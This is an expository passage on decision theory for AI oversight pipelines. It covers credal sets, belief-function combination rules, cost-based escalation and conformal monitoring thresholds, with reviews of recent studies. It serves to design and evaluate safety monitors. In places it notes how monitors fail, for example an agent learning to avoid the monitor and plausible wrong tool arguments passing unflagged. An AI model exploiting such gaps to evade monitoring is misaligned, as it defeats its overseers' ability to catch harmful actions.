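New evidence can also make a precise estimate vague. Suppose the probability that an action is harmful is exactly 0.5. A perfectly accurate monitor prints 1 or 0, but nobody knows which number means "harmful". Let q be the probability that 1 means "harmful", and assume that the meaning of 1 is independent of whether the action is harmful. If the monitor prints 1, the probability of harm becomes q, and if it prints 0, it becomes 1 − q. If q could be anywhere from 0 to 1, either reading widens the estimate from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

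This effect is called dilation, and it can occur even with an imperfect monitor. If the monitor is 90 percent accurate, either reading gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9. Dilation also occurs in the three-prisoners problem, where either answer from the jailer widens the probability of a pardon from 1/3 to a range of 0 to 1/2.

The philosopher Roger White used a similar example, with a painted-over coin, to argue against imprecise probabilities. A reading that nobody can interpret seems irrelevant, so it should leave the estimate at 0.5. And if someone knows that their estimate will become the range 0 to 1 whatever the monitor prints, it seems odd for them to hold a different estimate now.

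Defenders reply that dilation is the correct response, because the reading is irrelevant only if q is exactly 0.5, and nobody has grounds for that value. The philosopher James Joyce's picture of a committee also helps with the second objection. A member with q = 0.9 moves to 0.9 after a 1 and to 0.1 after a 0, which average to the original 0.5. So each member's present estimate matches the estimate that member expects to hold later.

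The two readings also produce different credal sets, although the bounds are identical. If a developer then learns that 1 means "harmful", the estimate becomes 1 after a reading of 1 and 0 after a reading of 0. A pipeline that had stored only "0 to 1" could not make that update. Running the monitor on one action known to be harmless would show which reading means "harmful" and remove the dilation.

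Dilation still has a drawback. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. Suppose releasing a harmful action incurs a loss of 10 and blocking any action incurs a loss of 6. Before the reading, releasing has an expected loss of 5, so a pipeline that minimizes the worst expected loss releases the action. After either reading, the worst expected loss of releasing is 10, so the pipeline blocks the action and incurs a loss of 6. Judged in advance, the pipeline would do better to accept an added loss of up to 1 to avoid the reading.

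Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, examine two ways to avoid dilation, either by changing the update rule or by allowing only credal sets that cannot dilate. In the monitor example, the second option would mean fixing q at 0.5, and credal sets are meant to avoid such unsupported precision.

### Whether rational belief must be sharp

Joyce's main argument for imprecise belief is that a single precise probability does not show how much evidence supports it. A credal set for the probability of heads can contain only 0.5 for a coin that has landed heads in half of many tosses, and every value from 0 to 1 for a coin of unknown bias.

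Second-order distributions also distinguish the two coins, but Levi's objection goes further. He argues that on some evidence any determinate number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", however clearly a person thinks (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, concedes that it is natural to have imprecise probabilities. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and no statistics or symmetry determine the probability that the next item is toothpaste. Elga still argues that a perfectly rational person must have a precise probability, because no acceptable rule connects imprecise probabilities to choices.

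The argument uses two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. The person knows in advance that they will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and cares only about money.

| | H is true | H is false | Expected gain if P(H) = 0.1 | Expected gain if P(H) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

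Bet A is favorable when the probability is below 0.6, and bet B is favorable when it is above 0.4, so someone with a precise probability always accepts at least one of them. For someone whose probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet is favorable under some distributions in the credal set and unfavorable under others. If they may therefore reject each bet, they may reject both and forgo a guaranteed $5, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

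Elga then rejects several repairs:

- Betting according to the midpoint, 0.45, would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. If the evidence can justify so precise a price, there is little reason to object to a precise probability.
- Narrowing the range to 0.6–0.8 after rejecting bet A would secure the $5 or a favorable bet B, but it would change the person's opinion about rain without any new evidence about rain.
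- Planning to accept B after rejecting A would make the person's obligations depend on an earlier offer, even though the consequences of B are the same with or without that offer.

Elga (2012) acknowledges a gap in this argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Suppose a person chooses the option with the best worst-case expected gain and foresees applying the same rule later. After accepting A, the worst expected gain is −$5 without B and +$5 with it, so the person would accept B. After rejecting A, the worst expected gain from B is −$7.50, so the person would reject B and end up with nothing. Foreseeing this, the person accepts A and then B. However, this rule can require paying to avoid information, as in the monitor example.

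Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also defends imprecise beliefs against Elga's argument. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They also defend rules that merely permit rejecting both bets.

The bets do not show that a pipeline needs one precise probability. Its developers can choose a policy for the whole sequence in advance, and accepting both bets has a higher expected value than rejecting both under every distribution in the credal set. Software can follow that policy even if, as Elga objects, a person has no reason to honor a plan at the moment of choice. Precision also doesn't prevent mistakes, since someone who wrongly puts H at 0.9 accepts only bet B and will probably lose $10.

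Precise probabilities have an advantage when developers want to score judges. A strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss, gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report their actual probability. A theorem shows that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) concludes from it that Joyce's support for imprecise beliefs is incompatible with his view that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational. The theorem also means that a pipeline can't use a single score of this kind to reward judges for reporting honest intervals.

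### Recent uses in AI

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use a credal set to decide when a language model should commit to a single answer. They add several separately fine-tuned LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to the same unchanged model. The lowest and highest probabilities that the adapters give an answer are its lower and upper bounds. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower bound exceeds the upper bound of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that remain possible.

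With three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the system committed to an answer on 73 to 91 percent of multiple-choice questions and was right on 89 to 98 percent of those. When the researchers corrupted the text accompanying the questions, the share it answered fell from 87 to 92 percent to between 65 and 71 percent. It still answered most questions, which suggests that the adapters often agreed despite the corruption.

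If the only possible verdicts are "safe" and "harmful", the rule commits only when every adapter gives the same verdict a probability above 0.5, so one faulty adapter can prevent a decision. Manchingal and colleagues also prove that adding adapters never narrows the intervals, so it can't make the panel more decisive. Even when the adapters agree, they can all be wrong, because they share a base model and its errors.

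*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) instead puts the imprecision into the training labels. If 70 percent of annotators call an item harmful, the method treats every probability of harm from 0.7 to 1 as possible. A classifier with two output layers learns from these sets of probabilities. One layer minimizes its loss under the least favorable label distribution in each set, and the other under the most favorable. The distance between the two layers' predictions serves as an uncertainty score, based on a measure from *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025).

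Wang and Chau tested the classifier with disagreements between human annotators, predictions from another model and artificially softened labels. They report a favorable balance of accuracy, calibration and identification of cases to defer. However, the label sets do not depend on the number of annotators. Seven votes out of ten and 700 out of 1,000 both give 0.7 to 1, and a single vote gives certainty. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 would give 0.58 to 0.75 for seven out of ten, 0.699 to 0.701 for 700 out of 1,000 and 0.33 to 1 for the single vote. Wang and Chau's theoretical guarantee also assumes that the true label distribution lies inside the set, and they do not cover missing labels.

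In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), Singh, Rodemann and colleagues use credal sets to describe a rule, not a state of belief. A regulator who can observe only a system's outputs offers licenses whose value depends on test results, and providers pay a fee to enter the market. The regulator wants entry to be profitable for every compliant provider and no others. Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the non-compliant distributions of test results form a closed, convex set.

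Suppose a rule requires at least 80 percent accuracy for each of two user groups. One model scores 95 percent for the first group and 70 for the second, and another scores 70 and 95. Both fail, but a provider that picks one at random for each request scores 82.5 percent for both groups and passes. The non-compliant set is therefore not convex. The regulator could ban every mixture of failing models, but this would also exclude a single model that scores 82.5 percent for each group. A requirement on average accuracy alone avoids the problem, because mixing models that fail it cannot produce a pass. The paper also includes experiments on fairness rules and on rules against reliance on misleading features. The guarantee depends on providers responding rationally to expected profit, since the licenses do not physically prevent anyone from deploying a model.

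In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an infra-Bayesian agent that chooses the action with the best worst-case expected reward. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose environment may not match any model they can represent, or may respond to their policy. Its update rule differs from conditioning each distribution in the set separately because it also keeps, for each distribution, the value of the outcomes that the observation ruled out.

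This change removes the incentive to avoid information in the monitor example. Suppose the pipeline's plan is to release the action whatever the monitor prints, and the monitor prints 1. For a member with a given q, releasing contributes an expected loss of 5q in this case and 5(1 − q) in the other, so the total is 5 for every q. Switching to blocking after a 1 would make the total 3 + 5(1 − q), which can be as high as 8. The pipeline therefore keeps to its plan and gains nothing by avoiding the reading.

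Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on simple repeated choices in which the state never changes. Its worst-case regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy) was lower than that of classical reinforcement-learning agents. The agent also chose the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box untouched. These tests are a proof of concept and do not show whether the method works in environments with many states, or whether its worst-case choices would be too cautious for a pipeline that has to release most harmless actions.

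## From combined signals to a decision

Blocking an action does not require believing that it is harmful. If the LLM judge times out on the backup deletion and no other signal arrives, the mass on "harmful" is 0. Stopping the deletion may still be right, because losing the only copy would be so damaging. A pipeline therefore needs a rule that weighs what the signals support against how bad each possible mistake would be. Guardrail software that simply fails open or closed applies such a rule but leaves the assumed severity of each mistake unspecified.

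### The cost of each mistake

Suppose that releasing a harmful action carries a loss of 100, blocking a safe one a loss of 20 and sending an action to a human reviewer a loss of 2. Assume for now that the reviewer always decides correctly. If p is the probability of harm, the expected loss is 100p for releasing, 20(1 − p) for blocking and 2 for review. The table compares three ways of entering the missing verdict.

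| Entry | Release | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero trust (p = 1) | 100 | 0 | 2 | Block |
| Even odds (p = 0.5) | 50 | 10 | 2 | Review |
| Total ignorance (worst case for p from 0 to 1) | 100 | 20 | 2 | Review |

Even odds and total ignorance represent different beliefs, but they lead to the same action here. Zero trust means skipping the review and assuming that the reviewer would have found harm. If the deletion is safe, the loss is then 20 instead of 2.

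At night, when no reviewer is available, the same costs favor blocking under all three entries. Suppose instead that a filter checks the tone of outgoing emails, and that releasing a rude message costs 1 while blocking a polite one costs 5. The expected costs of releasing and blocking are then 0.5 and 2.5 under even odds, and the worst-case costs are 1 and 5 under total ignorance. Even odds and total ignorance therefore both favor release, but zero trust would still block every unchecked email.

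With the losses assigned to the deletion, review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 2 and 90 percent. Without a reviewer, releasing the action has a lower expected loss than blocking it only when p is below 20/120, or about 17 percent, so it can be right to block an action that is 80 percent likely to be safe. For the tone filter, that limit is 5/6, or about 83 percent.

These limits also show when a more precise estimate is worth having. In the earlier credal example, three signals left the probability of harm between 2.2 and 10.6 percent. Every probability in that range favors review if a reviewer is available and release if not, so narrowing the range would not change the decision.

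Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer approves a share m of harmful actions, the worst-case loss from review is 2 + 100m. This exceeds the worst-case loss from blocking, which is 20, when m is above 18 percent.

### Turning masses into probabilities

Expected costs require a probability, but a mass function gives only a belief and a plausibility. As Denœux (2018) explains in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Smets kept belief functions for reasoning and converted them to probabilities only when someone had to act. Smets's conversion is called the pignistic transform, from the Latin word for a wager. It divides each mass equally among the possibilities in its set:

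P(x) = sum of m(A) / |A| over every set A that contains x

where |A| is the number of possibilities in A. For the classifier's reading, this makes the probability of safe 0.7 + 0.2/2 = 0.8, the same as in subjective logic with a base rate of 0.5.

The plausibility transform instead rescales the plausibilities of the single possibilities so they add up to 1. For the classifier, this gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

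The next table applies both transforms to the case in which the engineer puts 0.8 on safe and the judge puts 0.6 on harmful.

| Combination rule | Belief in safe | Uncommitted | P(safe), pignistic | P(safe), plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.615 | 0.154 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| PCR5 | 0.594 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Yager | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The choice of combination rule affects a decision only when the rules' results fall on opposite sides of a threshold. With a release threshold of 0.65, the deletion passes under Dempster's rule and fails under PCR5 and Yager's rule, whichever transform the pipeline uses. But that threshold makes sense only if a harmful release is about twice as bad as a wrong block. With losses of 100 for a harmful release and 20 for a wrong block, all three rules lead to review, or to blocking if there is no reviewer.

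Smets's main argument for the pignistic transform is that it is linear. If a coin toss determines which of two mass functions applies, converting their average into probabilities gives the same result as converting each one and then averaging. This property follows from the principle of maximizing expected utility, and Smets showed that no other transform has it. Using probabilities for decisions also protects against a Dutch book, a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

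The plausibility transform has a different advantage: it is compatible with Dempster's rule. Suppose two judges each put 0.6 on harmful and leave 0.4 uncommitted. The transform gives a 0.86 probability of harm whether the pipeline combines the judges' masses and then converts the result, or converts each judge's masses and then multiplies the odds. The pignistic transform gives 0.92 in the first order and 0.94 in the second. Cobb and Shenoy argue in *On the plausibility transformation method for translating belief function models* that the plausibility transform agrees with the meaning of belief functions in Dempster–Shafer theory, and that the pignistic transform sometimes appears not to. Denœux accepted that the plausibility transform is compatible with Dempster's rule, but knew of no argument for basing decisions on it.

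Like even odds, both transforms depend on how finely the frame divides the possibilities. Splitting harm into accidental and intentional harm lowers the pignistic probability of safe only from 0.69 to 0.67 under Dempster's rule, because little mass is uncommitted. Under Yager's rule, it falls from 0.60 to 0.51. The plausibility transform is more sensitive here. Its probability of safe falls from 0.67 to 0.50 under Dempster's rule, because it counts the same uncommitted mass once for each kind of harm. Smets proposed fixing a "betting frame" before making the decision. Denœux objects that it is not always clear how to choose one, and considers the choice a critical part of the design that users often overlook.

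*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) describes how the pignistic criterion can also rank one option above another that is never worse and sometimes better. This can happen when mass is divided equally among the possible costs instead of the possible facts. Suppose the backups have no other copy, a damaged copy or a good copy, and nobody knows which. Deleting them would cost 100, 10 or 0, respectively, and having a free repair tool would reduce the 10 to 0. Averaging the distinct costs gives 50 with the tool (100 and 0) and 36.7 without it, so having the tool looks worse. Averaging over the three possible facts gives the sensible figures of 33.3 with the tool and 36.7 without it. A pipeline should therefore convert masses on the facts to probabilities before it calculates costs.

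### Choosing with a range of probabilities

A pipeline can also skip the conversion and calculate a range of expected losses for each option. Suppose no reviewer is available and the probability of harm is between 0.05 and 0.5. The pipeline can release the deletion, block it, postpone it at a fixed loss of 17, or save a partial snapshot before releasing it. The snapshot adds a loss of 2 but reduces the loss from a harmful deletion by 3.

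| Option | Cost if safe | Cost if harmful | Range of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 5 to 50 |
| Release with snapshot | 2 | 99 | 6.9 to 50.5 |
| Block | 20 | 0 | 10 to 19 |
| Postpone | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for such cases:

- The worst-case rule, known as Γ-maximin, picks the option whose highest expected cost is lowest. Here it picks postponing.
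- Interval dominance rejects an option only if its lowest expected cost is above another option's highest. It keeps all four.
- Maximality rejects an option if some other option has a lower expected cost under every distribution in the credal set. It rejects the snapshot, because releasing without one is cheaper at every probability of harm in the range.
- E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is the best choice under at least one distribution. It keeps releasing, which is best below 17 percent, and blocking, which is best above that.

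Postponing is the choice under the worst-case rule, even though it is not the best option at any single probability of harm. Choosing at random, releasing one time in six and blocking otherwise, would do better, with an expected loss of 16.7 whatever the probability of harm. Troffaes counts this kind of argument in favor of E-admissibility, although few developers would want to release possibly harmful actions at random.

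Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. If the pipeline can only release or block, both rules keep both options here, because the range includes 17 percent. This means the evidence does not settle the choice, which is a natural trigger for escalation. The worst-case rule usually picks a single option even when nothing is known about the probabilities, so it suits a pipeline that has to act immediately.

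A less extreme alternative, the Hurwicz criterion, takes a weighted average of each option's highest and lowest expected costs. The weight on the highest cost is called the pessimism index. In the example, an index below 0.14 favors releasing, one above 0.78 favors postponing, and one in between favors blocking. In support, Denœux cites a theorem by Arrow and Hurwicz that, under certain axioms, a choice made in complete ignorance can depend only on the best and worst consequences of each option. The theorem does not determine the index, so someone still has to decide how cautious the pipeline should be.

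### Protecting against rare disasters

Expected loss averages over all outcomes, so minimizing it can mean accepting a small chance of a disaster. If 1 percent of releases are harmful and each harmful release causes a loss of 100, releasing has an expected loss of 1, which is less than the loss of 2 from review. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes. The worst 5 percent of releases include all the harmful ones and have an average loss of 20, so review is much better by this measure.

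CVaR still needs a correct probability of harm, and estimates of it are least reliable for rare events. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik et al., October 2026) therefore combines CVaR with credal sets. The method finds training examples that a neural network represents similarly to the new case. The credal set contains the distributions that explain those examples almost as well as the best-fitting one, and it is large when there are few similar examples. The decision rule protects against the worst distribution in the set.

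Simple counts illustrate the same principle. Suppose the set includes every crash probability that makes the data at least 5 percent as likely as the best-fitting value does. The set ranges from 0 to 45 percent after five observations without a crash, but only from 0 to 6 percent after fifty.

Löhr and colleagues tested their rule in a simulated driving task. A short route through three hazardous cells had a better average reward than a safe detour, but about 27 percent of drives along it ended in a crash. The agents planned from a fixed dataset, in which the number of observations of each hazardous cell was varied. An agent that maximized expected reward always took the short route. An agent that minimized CVaR but relied on its best estimate took the short route whenever the data contained no crash. The agent with credal sets never crashed, however few observations it had.

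On increasingly corrupted images of tissue samples, the new method matched or beat the other risk-averse methods on CVaR, with slightly lower average performance. The method depends on how well the network's internal representation captures similarity, and Löhr and colleagues leave open whether it can provide formal guarantees. The driving task also had a detour that was known to be safe. Blocking a deletion is a similarly safe option, but blocking an urgent security fix may be as dangerous as releasing a bad one, in which case caution favors neither option.

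### True, false or uncertain

Some safety engineers avoid numbers altogether. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose a method for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system meets some requirement. Every claim is true, false or uncertain. A claim supported directly by evidence counts as true or false only if the evidence meets four conditions:

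- It points consistently in one direction, and someone has actively looked for counterevidence.
- Its interpretation is not ambiguous or controversial.
- It comes from a trusted source without conflicts of interest, or another trusted party has verified it.
- The methods behind it are recognized and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

A claim that fails this test can still be used as an assumption if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond.

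Under Hafver and colleagues' new rule, a conclusion takes the value of its premise if the justification linking them is true, and is uncertain otherwise. For the backup deletion, the premise might be "a second copy exists" and the justification "the second copy can be restored". If nobody has tested a restore, the safety of the deletion is uncertain, even if the engineer is sure that the copy exists.

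One example is a tool that uses machine learning to find cracks in images. The claim was that the tool matched experts who inspect the structure in person, but the evidence was that it matched experts on a set of test images. Experts might find more cracks in person than in images, and this one unresolved doubt left the whole claim uncertain.

Hafver and colleagues state that any uncertain claim makes the top claim uncertain. This holds if the argument needs every premise. But in the usual three-valued logic, "A or B" is true if A is true, even if B is uncertain. A verified second copy would therefore be enough even if the status of a third were unknown.

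They also warn against replacing "uncertain" with a probability of 0.5. With A as the premise, B as the justification and C as the conclusion, the rule would become

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

If the second copy exists with probability 0.95 and can be restored with probability 0.5, the formula gives 0.725. The deletion would pass a threshold of 0.65, even though the chance of recovering the data from that copy is less than half.

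The three-valued method treats a trivial gap like a serious one. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think any remaining doubt should prompt more work on the argument. Doing that work is practical for a safety argument that engineers revise over weeks, but much less so for a pipeline that handles thousands of actions a day. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

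### Thresholds calibrated on past cases

Conformal prediction, by contrast, relies on records of outcomes. This family of methods gives error guarantees for a score without assuming that the score is a true probability. The score can be a classifier's output or a combined belief, so conformal prediction can add the guarantees that belief and plausibility lack on their own.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply a related method, conformal risk control, to text as a model generates it. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more unsafe text but causes more false alarms. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below a target ε, they choose the highest threshold for which

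n / (n + 1) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe cases in the calibration data and R is the share of them that set off an alarm. With 99 safe cases and a target of 5 percent, the threshold can allow at most four false alarms, because (4 + 1) / 100 = 0.05.

The same method can limit missed detections, using only the unsafe cases, but it can guarantee little about rare harms. If developers have nine confirmed cases of sabotage and the monitor catches all nine, the best available guarantee is a miss rate of at most 10 percent. A guarantee of 1 percent would require at least 99 cases without a miss.

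These guarantees hold on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version holds for all except a chosen small fraction of those sets, but it needs a more cautious threshold and usually more data. Both versions require past and future cases to come from the same distribution. A new model, or an agent that learns to avoid the monitor, would break this condition. A change in how often signals go missing would also break it if missing signals affect the score.

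Schirmer and colleagues compared their single-threshold monitors with sequential hypothesis tests, which accumulate evidence over the course of a response and must learn a separate model for each step. On mathematical problems, the single-threshold monitors flagged incorrect solutions about halfway through on average. The sequential tests flagged more incorrect solutions, but much later. The single-threshold monitors kept false alarms within the target in all the experiments, whereas one sequential test exceeded it at the strictest settings for one model.

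The quality of the signal mattered more than the choice of monitor. Calibration limits one kind of error, but it does not make a weak signal informative. Monitors using a classifier trained specifically to detect harmful text as it appears caught nearly all the harmful responses in one dataset, while those using a general-purpose safety classifier caught less than 80 percent in another. On the mathematical problems, at a false-alarm target of about 30 percent, monitors caught over 90 percent of incorrect solutions using a dedicated checking model, compared with about 50 percent using the generating model's own token probabilities.

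### Whether escalation beats chance

A monitor that withholds answers always reduces the number of wrong answers that reach users, even if it chooses which ones to withhold at random. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) therefore compares a monitor with withholding answers at random at the same rate. The monitor withholds the answer after an agent's second failed tool call, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. It takes about 7 microseconds per task and makes no calls to a language model.

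With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor abstained on 33.5 percent of 600 tasks. According to a simple text-matching score, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 percent. Abstaining at random at the same rate would have lowered it to 37.1 percent, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing which tasks to abstain on.

Gurram then rescored the 475 tasks for which software could check the agent's tool calls and answers against the correct results. The monitor had abstained on 186 of them. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong. It got 70 percent of all the tasks wrong, so abstaining on 186 tasks at random would be expected to catch 130 errors. Two identical runs can disagree on about 15 percent of tasks, which explains part of the shortfall, but the result does not support the idea that the monitor could identify wrong answers.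 Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucinations on every tool-calling model.

One reason is that the number check also reacted to list numbering and parts of dates. By the original scores, only 24 percent of its abstentions were on tasks that the agent got wrong. The monitor also missed the most damaging errors in the study. When Gurram replaced a correct argument in a tool call with a plausible wrong one, such as a different city, the call ran normally, so the failed-call check had nothing to detect.

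Newer agents make fewer malformed calls than GPT-4o-mini, but the comparison with chance applies to any escalation rule. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 80 percent of those while raising false alarms on 5 percent of the safe ones. It sends reviewers 575 actions, 80 of them harmful. The table uses the earlier costs and again assumes perfect reviewers.

| Policy | Reviews | Harmful releases | Total cost |
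|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Review the monitor's 575 alarms | 575 | 20 | 3,150 |
| Review 575 actions at random | 575 | about 94 | about 10,600 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

Escalating actions at random leads to a higher expected loss than releasing them all, because each review counts as a loss of 2 and releasing the average action has an expected loss of only 1. The monitor is worth using because the actions it flags have about a 14 percent probability of harm, compared with 1 percent for all actions. Even so, about six out of seven reviews of flagged actions find nothing wrong.

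The burden on reviewers also changes the thresholds. If a backlog raises the cost of a review from 2 to 10, for example because delays hold up other work, review has the lowest expected cost only when the probability of harm is between 10 and 50 percent. If a review costs more than about 16.7, it is never the best option at any probability. A monitor that abstained on a third of all tasks, as Gurram's did, would send more than 3,300 of the 10,000 actions to reviewers. If reviewers kept up by checking each case less carefully and missed more than 18 percent of harmful actions, blocking would again have the lower worst-case cost.

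## How belief functions have performed on AI judgments and safety arguments

Dempster's rule and its alternatives combine mass functions, but classifiers and LLM judges report scores or verdicts. Someone has to choose how to convert these into masses, so a test on real AI judgments measures the combined effect of the conversion and the rule. Safety arguments raise a similar problem, because their numbers usually come from expert opinion.

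### Twenty facts from one court case

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested several ways of combining evidence on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the Court had found at least one human-rights violation, which it had in 89.8 percent of the cases. The facts of a case average about 20 to 25 paragraphs. A "reader" scored each paragraph from 0 to 1 for how strongly it pointed to a violation, and a formula then combined the scores. One reader was a simple statistical model that used only word frequencies. The other two were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which scored a sample of 200 cases, half of them with violations.

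The table shows the results for all 1,000 cases with the word-frequency reader. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Combination method | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.834 | 0.111 |
| Belief propagation (discounts overlapping evidence) | 0.820 | 0.198 |
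| Product of likelihood ratios | 0.817 | 0.222 |
| Highest single score | 0.755 | 0.140 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.541 | 0.150 |

Dempster's rule ranked the cases barely better than chance. None of the methods produced good probabilities, since predicting 89.8 percent for every case would have had a Brier score of 0.092.

Saka also added conformal prediction, which gives an answer only if it can rule out the other one at a chosen error rate. With Dempster's rule, the system answered only a small fraction of cases and got about three-quarters of those wrong. Saka concludes that the rule is unsafe for long chains of evidence, because combining more than 20 confident sources produces near-certainty in the wrong answer.

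The imbalance in the data may explain much of this error rate. If the combined score indicates a near-certain violation in most cases, including many that had none, even a very high score cannot rule out "no violation". The system can then commit to an answer only when the score is unusually low, and that answer is always "no violation". At an error rate of 10 percent for each class, it would wrongly answer "no violation" in about 90 of the 898 cases with violations. Even if it also gave that answer correctly in 30 of the 102 cases without violations, three-quarters of its committed answers would be wrong.

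### The rule, the dependence or the masses

When there are only two possibilities, Dempster's rule multiplies plausibility ratios much as naive Bayes multiplies likelihood ratios. The product of likelihood ratios had an AUROC of 0.817 on the same cases, so multiplication alone does not explain the failure.

Dependence among the facts probably contributed. The paragraphs of a case describe the same events, so treating them as independent counts much of the evidence more than once. Saka found the same problem in a Bayesian calculation that did not correct for overlap. The calculation gave 96 percent of cases a probability of exactly 0.000, and its AUROC fell to 0.68. Weakening the evidence in proportion to the square root of the number of paragraphs restored the AUROC to about 0.81.

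The masses may matter just as much. In one case that Saka works through, a father could not establish paternity because the courts ruled that he had applied too late, and the Court found a violation. Opus's scores for the nine paragraphs, from lowest to highest, were 0.56, 0.58, 0.70 (twice), 0.81, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.97 (twice).

| Method | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Opus's overall estimate | 0.70 |
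| Mean of the nine scores | 0.79 |
| Product of likelihood ratios | 0.12 |
| The same product, corrected for overlap | 0.69 |
| Dempster's rule, with 0.1 of each mass uncommitted | 0.99997 |

The two uncorrected products give opposite results because they treat different scores as neutral. The Bayesian formula compares each score with the base rate of 0.898, so a paragraph with a score of 0.70 counts against a violation. The last row leaves 0.1 of the mass uncommitted and divides the other 0.9 according to the score, so any score above 0.5 counts in favor of a violation. This calculation is not from Saka, who says only that each mass function has an explicit uncommitted part.

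This second conversion would give almost every case a probability of violation close to 1. The word-frequency reader learned mostly from paragraphs in cases with violations, so its scores are probably high in general. A case with twenty paragraphs scored 0.85 and a case with twenty scored 0.95 would get probabilities that differ only from the twelfth decimal place. With more paragraphs, software would round both to exactly 1 and could no longer rank the cases.

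Separating the causes would require running Dempster's rule with several ways of converting the same scores to masses, including one that treats a paragraph as no evidence when its score equals the base rate. Another test could remove overlapping paragraphs. Saka did neither, so the results count against this particular combination of rule, masses and dependent facts. Saka is the study's only author and works at JudicialMind, a legal-AI company, and no other group has repeated the study yet.

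### Better triage or just more reviews

On the balanced sample of 200 cases, the combination methods made the language models' calibration worse. Expected calibration error rose from 0.158 to 0.457 for Opus and from 0.205 to 0.463 for GPT-5.5. Averaging the same paragraph scores gave errors of 0.160 for Opus and 0.125 for GPT-5.5.

Saka attributes the damage to a mismatched prior, because the Bayesian formula assumed that 89.8 percent of cases had violations when only half of the sample did. Saka says this pulled the results toward "violation", but the paternity case was pulled in the other direction. The formula multiplies by the prior odds of about 9 to 1 once, then divides by them for every paragraph. With nine paragraphs, this amounts to dividing by about 9 eight times.

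After removing Dempster's rule, Saka used the remaining methods to decide which cases to automate and which to send to a human. The table compares this pipeline with each model's own overall estimate. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| System | Cases sent to review | Errors sent to review | Errors among automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 49% | 69% | 14% |
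| Opus with combination | 79% | 87% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 41% | 68% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 with combination | 78% | 87% | 20% |

More of the combined pipeline's errors reach a reviewer, so Saka calls it safer. But it also sends far more cases to review, and the decisions it still automates are wrong more often. Simply sending reviewers more of each model's least confident cases might do at least as well.

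A tuned version did better on the full set of 1,000. It recalibrated the scores, corrected for the number of paragraphs and set a separate threshold for each answer. With a target accuracy of 95 percent, it automated 14 percent of cases and was right on 96.8 percent of them. It sent 96.3 percent of its errors to review, while reviewing the same number of cases at random would catch 86 percent. The untuned version caught 72.1 percent of errors by reviewing 70.9 percent of cases, which is hardly better than chance.

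The tuned version's guarantee was unreliable for the rarer answer, "no violation". The error rate for that answer exceeded its limit in 46 percent of 200 random splits of the data. Each split had too few "no violation" cases to set the threshold reliably, and an oversight pipeline would have the same problem with confirmed sabotage.

### Three judges on one answer

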